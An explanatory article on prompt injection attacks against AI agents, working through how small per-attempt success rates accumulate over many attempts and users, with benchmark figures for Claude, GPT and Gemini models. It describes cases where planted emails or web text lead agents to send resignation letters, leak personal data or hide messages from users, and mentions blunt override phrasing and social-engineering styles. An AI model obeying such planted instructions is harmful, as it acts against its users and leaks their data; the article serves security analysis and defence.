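# How small prompt injection success rates add up over many attempts and many users

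## Prompt injection and defences that work most of the time

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. An attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction, and the model does something that neither the software's developer nor its user asked for. Known defences stop the attack most of the time. People disagree about whether that is good enough, because AI systems now read a lot of text that strangers can write, and an attacker whose first message fails can send another.

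Agents are the systems most exposed to prompt injection. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as email, a browser or a command line, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text for a person to read. The surrounding software gives the model the user's request and a description of the tools, and the model responds with a tool call, such as a search of the inbox. The software runs the call and adds the result to the text the model works from, then the model makes its next call, until the task is finished. After a few rounds, much of that text has come from tools rather than from the user, and outsiders may have written some of it.

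### An email from a stranger

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example involving Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. An attacker sends the user an email that instructs the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent reads the attacker's email and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

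OpenAI produced this attack in its own testing. It had trained a second model to find weaknesses in the browser agent, rewarding it when an attack worked, and used the attacks this model found to train a more resistant version of the agent. The attack required only an email address, because the agent already had access to the mailbox and the authority to send from it.

EchoLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot, worked in much the same way. It started from one prepared email to a company mailbox. According to Infostart's *Rejtett parancsokkal is vezérelhető a mesterséges intelligencia, és súlyosak a következmények* (2026), a Hungarian news report, when an employee later asked Copilot a question, it could pull in that email as a relevant source, along with its hidden command. The employee did not have to click a link or open an attachment. Criminals have since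 tried similar attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes messages that the security firm Barracuda analysed in October 2026. They carried a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the AI assistant that summarises the inbox. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

An email like this is a hostile document, a term that also covers any web page, file or tool result containing an injection. An attempt is one reading of one hostile document by one agent. If the agent then takes the action the attacker intended, the attempt has ended in compromise.

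### Direct and indirect injection

The first prompt injections were direct, meaning that the attacker was the user and typed the hostile text straight into the system. In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was asked to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the task and print a taunt instead, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. The programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name, by analogy with an older attack on databases. Days later a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to reveal its own instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

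In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection, in which a third party tries to make an agent act against its user's wishes by planting instructions in content the agent reads. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to the person looking at it, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when the chatbot read the page from the browser's sidebar. In some of the attacks they described, the attacker leaves the instructions where an agent may find them, such as on a page pushed up the search rankings or in a public code repository. In others, the attacker sends them directly to a chosen target, for example in emails to personal assistants.

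Someone who injects instructions into their own session mostly gets what their own account allows, but someone who plants them in text that another person's agent reads can use that person's account. A single planted text can reach everyone whose agent retrieves it. Greshake and colleagues wrote that millions of users could be affected, at a time when few assistants could do much more than search and summarise.

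### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose a manager asks an employee to summarise the letters on a desk, and one letter contains instructions to ignore the manager, find the salary spreadsheet and send it to an outside address. Most people would summarise that letter or report it, because they know who wrote it and who is entitled to give them orders.

A language model has no separate channel for that knowledge. Software combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and whatever the tools have returned into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes which tokens are likely to come next, the software appends one, and the process repeats. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, which summarises a 2026 report from the software-security organisation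 OWASP, traces prompt injection to this design. Developers can put labels around the outside text, but these are also tokens in the same sequence, and the model has only been trained to tend to follow them.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, and programmers found a real fix for it. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. A careless site builds a command, such as one to find a user by name, by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types a closing quotation mark followed by an order to delete the table of users can get the table deleted. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query. They write the command with a blank in it and pass the visitor's text to the database separately, as a value for the blank. The database then handles whatever the visitor types as a value and never as part of the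 command.

In 2022, Willison hoped for a language model with separate inputs for instructions and data. In April 2023 he added a note to the same post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. David C came to a similar view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine processes commands and values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. The post recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not using language models in any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

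### Two kinds of defence

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) divides defences by what they can guarantee. A probabilistic defence makes compromise less likely without ruling it out. An enforced limit, which Microsoft calls a deterministic defence, is a rule that ordinary software applies outside the model, so it holds whatever an attacker gets the model to output. For example, a mail program might send nothing until the user presses the send button.

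Safety training is the most basic probabilistic defence. Anthropic trains its Claude models on simulated web pages that contain injections and rewards them for refusing to comply. Other defences alter outside text before it reaches the model. In one version of a Microsoft technique called Spotlighting, the software inserts a special character between all the words of an outside document, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. A third approach is a detector, a separate classifier that scans incoming text for signs of an attack.

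All of these defences depend on a learned response to text, and someone can always write text that the training did not anticipate. Their effectiveness also varies. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models, found that stronger written instructions to the model were the most effective single measure it tested, though their effect on ordinary work differed between models. Classifiers built to monitor chat conversations did poorly against instructions hidden in an agent's environment.

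Enforced limits offer a firmer guarantee than probabilistic defences but cannot simply replace them. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) cite losses of up to 30% in completed tasks on a standard benchmark for agents under strict limits of this kind. Microsoft says that no one yet knows how to detect injections deterministically. Most agents therefore depend on probabilistic defences for at least part of their protection.

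### What a success rate measures

Probabilistic defences are usually measured by their attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that end in compromise for a stated set of attacks, tasks and defences. The rate for a single model can vary greatly with these conditions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts worked. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. In November 2025 Anthropic published its own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, tested against an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques known to be effective. The rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards around it.

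The same model has rates of 0.5%, 1.4% and 8.0% because the attackers, tasks, safeguards and tests of success differed. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also gave the user a final reply with no sign of it, which is harder to achieve than the action alone.

Suppose that the model and its safeguards stay fixed. Some attempts will still work where others fail, and the variation has three sources.

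The first is random sampling by the model. The model scores every possible next token, and in most products the software then picks among the likely ones partly at random, so identical input can lead to different output. In *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, Selvi (2024) shows an injected text that failed once and then worked when he repeated it unchanged. A tester used to databases, which respond the same way every time, would have declared the system safe after the first try. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a more realistic example, an email that external researchers devised in 2025 to make ChatGPT send an employee's name and address to an outside destination. The email worked half the time with one fixed request from the user.

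An injection's success also depends on its wording. Early injections could be blunt orders to disregard previous instructions, which newer models often ignore. The most effective attacks that OpenAI now sees resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people. The 2025 email read like a routine note about a company restructuring, but halfway down it claimed that the assistant had full authority to proceed. Test results can also depend heavily on which attacks are used. In the August 2025 tests that Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes, new safeguards cut the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% on the main collection of 123 cases, and from 35.7% to zero on a special set of four browser-specific attack types.

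The remaining source is the scenario, a test case made up of a user task, a place where the attacker can write, and an action the attacker wants. In one scenario from the competition, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Scenarios differ widely in difficulty. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents that called tools through text, 3.13% against agents that operated a graphical screen, and 2.51% against coding agents. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

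An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that every attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding, or that attacks succeed almost every time in a few scenarios and fail in the rest.

### The argument from accumulation

Measured rates have fallen since those tests. According to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on the later Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

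Many people in the field doubt that a low rate settles the matter. Willison (2025) called the 11.2% of August 2025 "still a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic itself described a rate of 1% as a meaningful risk when it published the improved figures that November. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, and Microsoft advises developers to design their systems on the expectation that some attacks will succeed. The reasoning behind such remarks has four premises:

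1. Each attempt has some chance of success above zero. Probabilistic defences shrink that chance and do not remove it.
2. Attempts are numerous. Agents read a great deal, attackers can send another message at little cost, and one product may serve millions of people.
3. Chances accumulate over attempts, so that the probability of at least one success climbs as the attempts go on.
4. One success is enough. A single compromise can do the harm that the defence was there to prevent, and nobody can call back a confidential file once a stranger has it.

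With enough attempts, at least one prompt injection is close to certain to succeed, however small the chance that any particular attempt works. The attempts can be counted across one person's mailbox over several years, a company with thousands of employees, or the entire user base of a popular assistant. A larger group faces more attempts, but a success somewhere in it is weaker evidence of any one member's risk.

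## How small chances add up

Chances accumulate over attempts as a matter of arithmetic. Willison explained the intuition in June 2025, in response to people who tell him that a defence that works 99% of the time is worth having because no security fix is perfect. He replied that nothing people do with relational databases would be safe if protection against SQL injection were only 99% effective. Whether 99% is too low for prompt injection depends on the number of attempts and on whose safety is in question.

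### From one attempt to many

Let p be the attack success rate, so that a single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Suppose also that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not alter the chances of any other. Two attempts then both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Either every attempt fails or at least one succeeds, so:

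chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For 100 attempts with a 1% chance of success each, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success. Adding the chances would give 100%, which is too high because some runs of 100 attempts contain two or three successes and others contain none. The sum, np, is the expected number of successes, which is the average count over many such runs.

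When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, which gives a simpler version:

chance of at least one success ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

For 100 attempts at 1%, the approximation 1 − e^(−np) gives 63.2% and the exact formula 63.4%. The approximation is inaccurate at high rates. Three attempts at 50% succeed at least once 87.5% of the time, but it gives 77.7%. At low rates the error is negligible, and the chance of at least one success depends only on np, the number of attempts times the success rate per attempt. If a defence halves the success rate, an attacker can offset it by sending twice as many messages. The chance of at least one success reaches 50% when np is about 0.69 and 95% when np is about 3.

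| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed for a 50% chance | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.996% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

If the success rate falls tenfold, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of succeeding at least once. With any rate above zero, that chance still climbs towards 100% as the attempts continue. In practice, a rate above zero can be low enough if the chance stays small over all the attempts that anyone will ever make.

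The formula uses a success rate per attempt, but some published rates cover several attempts. The 1.4% that Anthropic measured for Claude Opus 4.5 is a rate per attempt, although the automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. At that rate, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 76% of the time. The 2.0% from Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 5 covers up to 15 attempts. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the matching rate for a single attempt, 0.2%, in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. At 0.2% per attempt, the formula gives about 3% after 15 attempts, somewhat more than the 2.0% found in the test.

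The attempts need not all have the same success rate. If the rates differ, the chance of at least one success is 1 minus the product of each attempt's chance of failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the aggregate risk. They study rare misbehaviour by language models in general, such as giving out instructions for making chlorine gas, but prompt injection presents the same difficulty. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so misbehaviour too rare to appear in testing can still appear in use. They add that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to cause misbehaviour. For prompt injection, one attempt with a 50% chance of success adds as much to the expected number of successes as 500 attempts with a 0.1% chance each.

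### An invented service with a million users

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a million people use an assistant that reads 50 documents a day for each of them. One document in 100,000 contains an injection attempt, and 0.1% of those attempts succeed.

The assistant reads 50 million documents a day, and 500 of them are hostile. Each hostile document is one attempt. At a success rate of 0.1%, the expected number of compromises is 0.5 a day. The chance of at least one compromise is 39% on a given day and 97% over a week. Over 30 days, the chance that all 15,000 attempts fail is about 1 in 3 million.

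Counting the harmless documents does not change this result. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models a similar mixture for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. Only some of the prompts in the stream are harmful, and the rest can never count as a success. If n counts every prompt in the stream, the rate to use is the harmful share multiplied by the success rate of the harmful prompts. (The paper's printed formula for independent prompts leaves out the harmful share.) In the invented service, that rate is 1 in 100 million for each document the assistant reads. Multiplying it by 50 million documents a day gives the same 0.5 compromises a day as before.

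Three quantities come out of the example, and they are easy to confuse:

- **Population risk** is the chance that at least one user, somewhere, suffers a compromise in a given period. For the invented service it is close to 100% within a month.
- **The expected count** is the average number of compromises across all users. It is 0.5 a day, or about 180 a year.
- **Individual risk** is the chance that one given user suffers a compromise. The assistant reads 18,250 documents a year for each user, of which 0.18 are hostile on average, so the yearly risk is about 1 in 5,500.

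It is nearly certain that at least one user will be compromised within a month, but each user's risk for that month is roughly 1 in 67,000. About five users in six will go the whole year without their assistant reading a hostile document. Each user's risk over the year is 1 in 5,500, which still leaves the provider with about 180 compromises to deal with.

For an organisation, the relevant number can lie between these extremes. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees on the invented service, and an attacker who takes over any one assistant can reach files the whole company shares. The company then cares about the population risk for its 5,000 employees. It faces about 910 attempts a year, so its chance of at least one compromise in a year is about 60%.

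The individual figure is also an average over people who aren't specifically targeted. If an attacker sends one person 1,000 hostile emails in a year, the assistant reads them all, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. The average is therefore of little use to someone who has reason to expect targeted attacks, such as a finance director.

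### Working back from a target

The calculation also runs in reverse. Someone who decides how much risk to accept, and knows how many attempts to expect, can work out the success rate that the defence has to achieve. If R is the acceptable chance of at least one compromise in n attempts, then

required success rate = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

which is close to R/n when R is small.

Suppose the provider of the invented service wants at most a 1% chance that any of its million users is compromised in a year. With 182,500 attempts in that year, the success rate per attempt must be no higher than about 5.5 in 100 million. The assumed rate of 0.1% is about 18,000 times too high. The 0.2% that Schneier quotes for Claude Opus 5 would be about 36,000 times too high, although it comes from a test whose attacks may be more or less effective than those that strangers send.

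The same target of 1% a year allows higher success rates for smaller groups. The company with 5,000 employees would need to keep the rate to about 1.1 in 100,000. A single user could tolerate 5.5%, which is higher than the 3.1% per attempt that Schneier's figures give for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two people who agree on every input can therefore disagree about whether a defence is good enough if one is thinking of a single user and the other of the provider.

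A 1% chance of any compromise among a million users is a strict standard. A provider might decide it could cope with ten compromises a year, investigating each one and compensating the user. That would allow a success rate of about 5.5 in 100,000, a thousand times higher than under the strict standard, and each user's yearly risk would be 1 in 100,000. This looser standard is sensible if the harm from each compromise is limited to one user and can be put right, but not if a single compromise could expose every customer's records.

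### How the answer moves with each input

The expected count is the product of the number of users, the documents read for each user, the hostile share and the success rate. A tenfold change in any of these inputs changes the expected count tenfold. The other results do not all change by the same factor, as the table shows for reductions in each input of the invented service.

| One change to the invented service | Expected compromises a day | Chance of at least one in 30 days | Yearly risk for a given user | Success rate needed for a 1% yearly chance of any compromise |
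|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.5 | over 99.9999% | 1 in 5,500 | 5.5 in 100 million |
| 100,000 users, not a million | 0.05 | 78% | 1 in 5,500 | 5.5 in 10 million |
| 5 documents a day, not 50 | 0.05 | 78% | 1 in 55,000 | 5.5 in 10 million |
| One document in a million hostile | 0.05 | 78% | 1 in 55,000 | 5.5 in 10 million |
| Success rate of 0.01%, not 0.1% | 0.05 | 78% | 1 in 55,000 | 5.5 in 100 million |

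A tenfold increase in any one of the number of users, the number of documents per user, the share of documents that are hostile or the success rate per attempt would raise the expected number of compromises to five a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day to 99.3%. It would also raise a given user's yearly risk to about 1 in 550, unless the only change was in the number of users. Adding users does not increase the risk to existing ones unless the service's size attracts more attackers and so raises the hostile share.

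Because the expected number of successful injections is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, a provider can reduce it without making the model more resistant. If the provider blocks nine in ten hostile documents before the assistant reads them, and the remaining ones are no more effective than those it blocked, the expected number falls by as much as it would if the success rate were cut to a tenth. Having the assistant read a tenth as many documents from strangers would have the same effect.

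Once the population risk is close to 100%, it is not very sensitive to the inputs. Suppose that the hostile share and the success rate are both ten times lower than in the invented example. The expected number of compromises falls from 180 a year to 1.8, and each user's yearly risk falls to about 1 in 550,000, but the chance of at least one compromise in the year is still 84%. The claim that someone will be compromised is therefore fairly safe even when the inputs are rough guesses. It is also uninformative, since it can be true of both a service with two compromises a year and one with 180.

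### What the calculation assumes

The figures above assume that attempts are independent, that every attempt has the same chance of success, and that the defender does not respond. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the figures may be too high or too low.

Independence matters most for the population risk. Suppose the 500 hostile documents each day are all copies of one text, with a new text each day. Suppose also that each text works either on every assistant that reads it or on none, and that one text in 1,000 works. The expected count is still 0.5 a day, and each user's yearly risk is still about 1 in 5,500. But the chance of at least one compromise in a year drops from near certainty to 31%, because there are only 365 separate texts. When a text does work, it compromises 500 users on the same day. When attacks succeed or fail together, the formula therefore overstates the chance of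 at least one compromise and does not show how many users could be compromised in one day.

Attempts can also depend on each other because the attacker learns. An attacker who studies why one message failed may write a better one, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. A calculation that uses the success rate of first attempts will then underestimate the overall chance of success.

Assuming one constant success rate causes little error when attempts are spread over many users and tasks, because the expected number of successes depends only on the average rate. It causes more error when all the attempts are on one target. Suppose the average rate is 0.1% because injections succeed 1% of the time against one assistant in ten and never against the other nine. A thousand attempts, each on an assistant picked at random, still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If all thousand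 are on a single assistant picked at random, the chance falls to about 10%, because nine in ten assistants are not vulnerable.

Feng and colleagues derive the same pattern for jailbreaks. The chance of success grows more slowly when the attacker keeps trying for one harmful answer, and it levels off below 100% if attacks on some targets never succeed. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) measured success rates for each task on a small open model. They calculated that an average success rate of 44% on one attempt would rise to only 60% after ten, compared with 99.7% under the simple formula.

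A single average also hides differences between users. In the example with one vulnerable assistant in ten, the average yearly risk is about 1 in 5,500, but a tenth of users have a risk of about 1 in 550 and the rest have none.

The remaining assumption is that the defenders do not react. A provider that finds a working attack can block the text, retrain the model or switch off a tool. Reacting only after the first compromise cannot change the chance of having one, but it can greatly reduce the number that follow. In the invented service, the first compromise comes after about two days on average. If the provider then took 30 days to shut out all further attacks, it would face about 16 compromises in the year instead of 180. A provider that noticed failed attempts and acted on them could also lower the chance of the first compromise. Other attackers can react too. If word of a working attack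 spreads before the provider blocks it, imitators will raise the hostile share, and the formula will understate the number of compromises.

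## Repeated attempts against the same target

Repeated attempts against one target rarely meet the assumptions behind the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n. Some scenarios are easy to exploit and others are nearly immune, so an attacker who has failed 20 times is probably facing a hard one. Success within k attempts (the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first k attempts works) therefore tends to rise more slowly than the formula predicts.

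### The same average from different scenarios

Suppose two agents are each tested on the same 1,000 scenarios. Every attempt against agent A has a 1% chance of success in any scenario. Attempts against agent B always succeed in 10 of the scenarios and always fail in the other 990. A test with one attempt per scenario would measure an attack success rate of about 1% for both agents.

The agents look very different once the attacker can retry. The table adds agent C, for which each attempt has a 10% chance of success in 100 of the scenarios and no chance in the rest.

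| Attempts in each scenario | Agent A: 1% everywhere | Agent C: 10% in a tenth of scenarios | Agent B: 100% in a hundredth of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10% | 1% |

A tester could tell A from B by repeating the ten attempts that worked. All ten would work again against B, but there is only about a 10% chance that any would work against A. Whoever runs the agent could make B safe by taking it off ten tasks, but there is no such list of tasks for A.

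The general result behind the table is Jensen's inequality. If a curve bends upwards, the average of its values at several points is higher than its value at the average of those points. The chance that k attempts all fail, (1 − p)^k, bends upwards as a function of p when k is at least 2. A mixture of easy and hard scenarios therefore leaves more of them unbroken than if every scenario had the average success rate.

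If two scenarios have per-attempt success rates of 0% and 2%, the chance of at least one success after 100 attempts on each is 0% for the first and 87% for the second, an average of 43%. If both had a rate of 1%, the average would be 63%. The mixed pair has a lower average because half the attempts go to a scenario where they never succeed, and many of the others go to one where an earlier attempt has already succeeded.

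If attempts are independent and each scenario has a fixed success rate, the simple formula gives an upper limit on the average success rate within k attempts. Only an attacker who learns from failures could exceed it.

Attempts within a scenario can be independent and still look dependent to someone who doesn't know which scenario they are in. Against agent C, the first attempt in a randomly chosen scenario has a 1% chance of success. If 20 attempts fail, the probability that the scenario is one of the vulnerable ones drops from 10% to 1.3%, and the 21st attempt has only a 0.13% chance of success. The chance falls because the failures are evidence that the scenario isn't vulnerable, not because the agent has become more resistant.

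All this assumes that the attempts happen in the same scenario. If the agent is doing a new, randomly chosen task each time it reads one of the attacker's emails, the formula holds even for agent B. A person who gives an agent many kinds of work is closer to this case than a company that uses it for one routine job. An attacker who already knows which tasks are vulnerable can wait for one of them instead of relying on the average success rate.

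The wording of the message has a similar effect. Suppose that half of all possible messages always work on a given agent and half never do. An attacker who keeps sending the same message has a 50% chance of success, however many times they send it, while one who writes a new message each time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

In a small test, Aljumaily and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to summarise documents containing an injected tool call. They tried six styles of attack, with and without a warning in the prompt, and sampled each combination 24 times. Without the warning, an instruction attributed to the document's owner worked 50% of the time, and a supposed urgent system notice 4%.

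Repeated attempts were nevertheless close to independent. Their dispersion ratio, the variation in the results divided by the variation expected from independent attempts, was 1.24. The calculated chance of success within ten attempts was 99.6% for an attacker who knew the best style and 93.6% for one who kept resending a single prompt. This is weak evidence that attempts are nearly independent in general, because it comes from one small model and one type of task, and the raw log no longer exists. At a 50% success rate, clustering would also have little effect on the chance of success within ten attempts.

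### Rates that developers publish

Measuring how the success rate changes with repeated attempts requires results for more than one number of attempts, and not every developer publishes them. VentureBeat compared the documentation for three models in early 2026 and found such figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 3. Anthropic publishes its figures in system cards, the capability and safety reports that accompany its new models. Tests differ in their definition of an "attempt" and in the attacker they use.

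The test that produced the 0.2% for Claude Opus 5 uses a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, which nobody rewrites in response to the model being tested. Gray Swan built the set with several model developers and government institutes in Britain and the United States. Contestants wrote attacks for 28 scenarios in which success meant irreversible harm, such as leaked private data or an unwanted payment. The attacks in the final set were chosen because they worked well across several models.

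Some of the gap between the 2.0% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5 within 15 attempts and the formula's 3.0% could be rounding, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.15% would predict 2.2%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the shortfall is much clearer. Its rate was 3.1% on one attempt and 20.0% within 15, compared with a prediction of 38%. (The Claude models ran without additional safeguards. The other developers' models ran on their public services, which may have had some.)

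Other tests use an adaptive attacker, which changes its next attempt based on earlier failures. Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, improves its attacks using search, reinforcement learning and human insights. Anthropic used it to test Claude Opus 4.6 in computer use, where the agent operates a graphical screen. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before acting, the attack success rate was 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Additional safeguards reduced these rates to 9.7% and 57.1%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would exceed 99% by the 24th attempt without the additional safeguards and by the 46th with them.

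The 200-attempt figures reflect both repetition and learning. If Shade's attempts improved after the first, the total should have been higher than repetition alone would achieve. It still fell well short of the prediction that assumes independent attempts, so the differences between scenarios must have outweighed any learning.

Anthropic notes that this test used simplified scenarios, injections that the agent could always find, and a strong attacker trained against Claude. The company expects lower rates in real deployments.

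### Many successes in few scenarios

For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports the share of all of Shade's attempts that worked, not the rate for a first attempt. It also reports the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. Together, these numbers show how concentrated the successes were in particular scenarios.

In computer use, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking. All of the successes, about 15, came in a single scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. If every scenario had shared the average success rate, Shade would have been expected to succeed at least once in about nine of the 14.

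In coding, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, almost the same as the 0.54% in computer use, but its successes were spread across more scenarios. It broke 13 of the 40 coding scenarios, with an average of three or four successful attempts in each of those. Opus 5 was therefore more exposed to repeated attempts in coding, despite the similar per-attempt rates. An attacker with 200 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario would have had a 33% chance of success in coding and a 7% chance in computer use.

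Slight differences between the two versions of Shade may explain part of the gap. The computer use version optimised its attacks directly against the test cases. The coding version had refined its attacks on the same scenarios with earlier models before Anthropic used it on the newer ones.

The table compares several of Anthropic's results with the independent prediction. All are for models with extended thinking and, unless stated, without additional safeguards.

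| Model and test | Attacker | Success rate per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Independent prediction | Observed success within that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan set | Fixed set | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan set | Fixed set | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | Adaptive | 17.8% (first attempt) | 200 | over 99.99% | 78.6% |
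| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use with safeguards | Adaptive | 9.7% (first attempt) | 200 | over 99.99% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | Adaptive | 0.3% (first attempt) | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | Adaptive | 0.54% (all attempts) | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | Adaptive, trained on earlier models | 0.56% (all attempts) | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | Adaptive | 3.70% (all attempts) | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
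| Claude Sonnet 5, browser | Adaptive | 0.93% (all attempts) | 10 | 8.9% | 7.0% |

Every observed figure is below the prediction, but the size of the gap varies a lot. In the browser test, professional testers' attacks were tried ten times in each of 129 environments. About 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, in 11 environments, and about 12 succeeded against Sonnet 5, a smaller Claude model, in nine. Opus 5 therefore had about four times as many successful attempts, but only two more environments where any attempt succeeded. News reports quote a zero for Opus 5 from this test, but that result is with auto mode, a set of safeguards that screens what the agent reads and what it tries to do.

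Success rates can also have different denominators. In Anthropic's browser test for Opus 4.6, the attacker wrote ten injections for each of 389 scenarios. The success rate excluded injections the model never viewed, rather than counting them as failed attacks. Anthropic explains that the 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards is also a share of the attacks the model encountered, not the share of environments in which an attack succeeded. A reader cannot use that figure to calculate the chance that the model resists 100 attempts without knowing how the successes were distributed.

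The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% rate would give 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The measured rate was fairly close to this prediction at ten attempts but far below it at 100, as you would expect if the easy scenarios were broken early. But Anthropic and Gray Swan later corrected grading errors in the benchmark, and Anthropic stopped reporting its tests of direct injection by users. Its revised figure for indirect injection against Opus 4.5 is 16.5% within 100 attempts.

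### Fewer successes or fewer breakable scenarios

A defence can make each attempt less likely to succeed without reducing the share of scenarios an attacker breaks over many attempts. In Anthropic's computer-use tests with extended thinking, the single-attempt success rate fell from 28.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, but attackers broke 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts against both models. Without extended thinking, the single-attempt rate fell from 35.4% to 20.0%, and the share broken within 200 attempts was 85.7% for both.

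In Anthropic's computer-use test with extended thinking, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 7.14% with Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.54% with Opus 5, and the number of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded fell from seven to one. Against a patient attacker, that is far more useful than a drop in the attempt rate alone. But the test had only 14 scenarios, and someone attacking a real product might find an opening that none of them contains.

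Safeguards around the model can also reduce the number of successful attempts without reducing the number of scenarios an attacker can break. One of Anthropic's safeguards is a set of probes, which are detectors that run on tool results. In computer use, the probes cut the share of successful attempts against Sonnet 5 with extended thinking from 2.25% to 1.46%, but Shade still broke four of the 14 scenarios. In coding, they cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to four.

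The average success rate over scenarios is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can choose between them. An attacker who found the one weak computer-use scenario for Opus 5, and had the same 7.5% chance of success on every attempt there, would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 attempts. If the attacker spread those attempts across all 14 scenarios, most would be wasted. It is therefore worth finding out what the weak scenario has in common with the tasks that real users give the agent.

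Weakness can also be concentrated in one kind of interface. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of Shade's attempts in coding, even without safeguards, but Shade's attacks succeeded in most computer-use scenarios. Claude Haiku 5.5, the newest Claude model, has a milder version of the same pattern. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, writes that it largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use.

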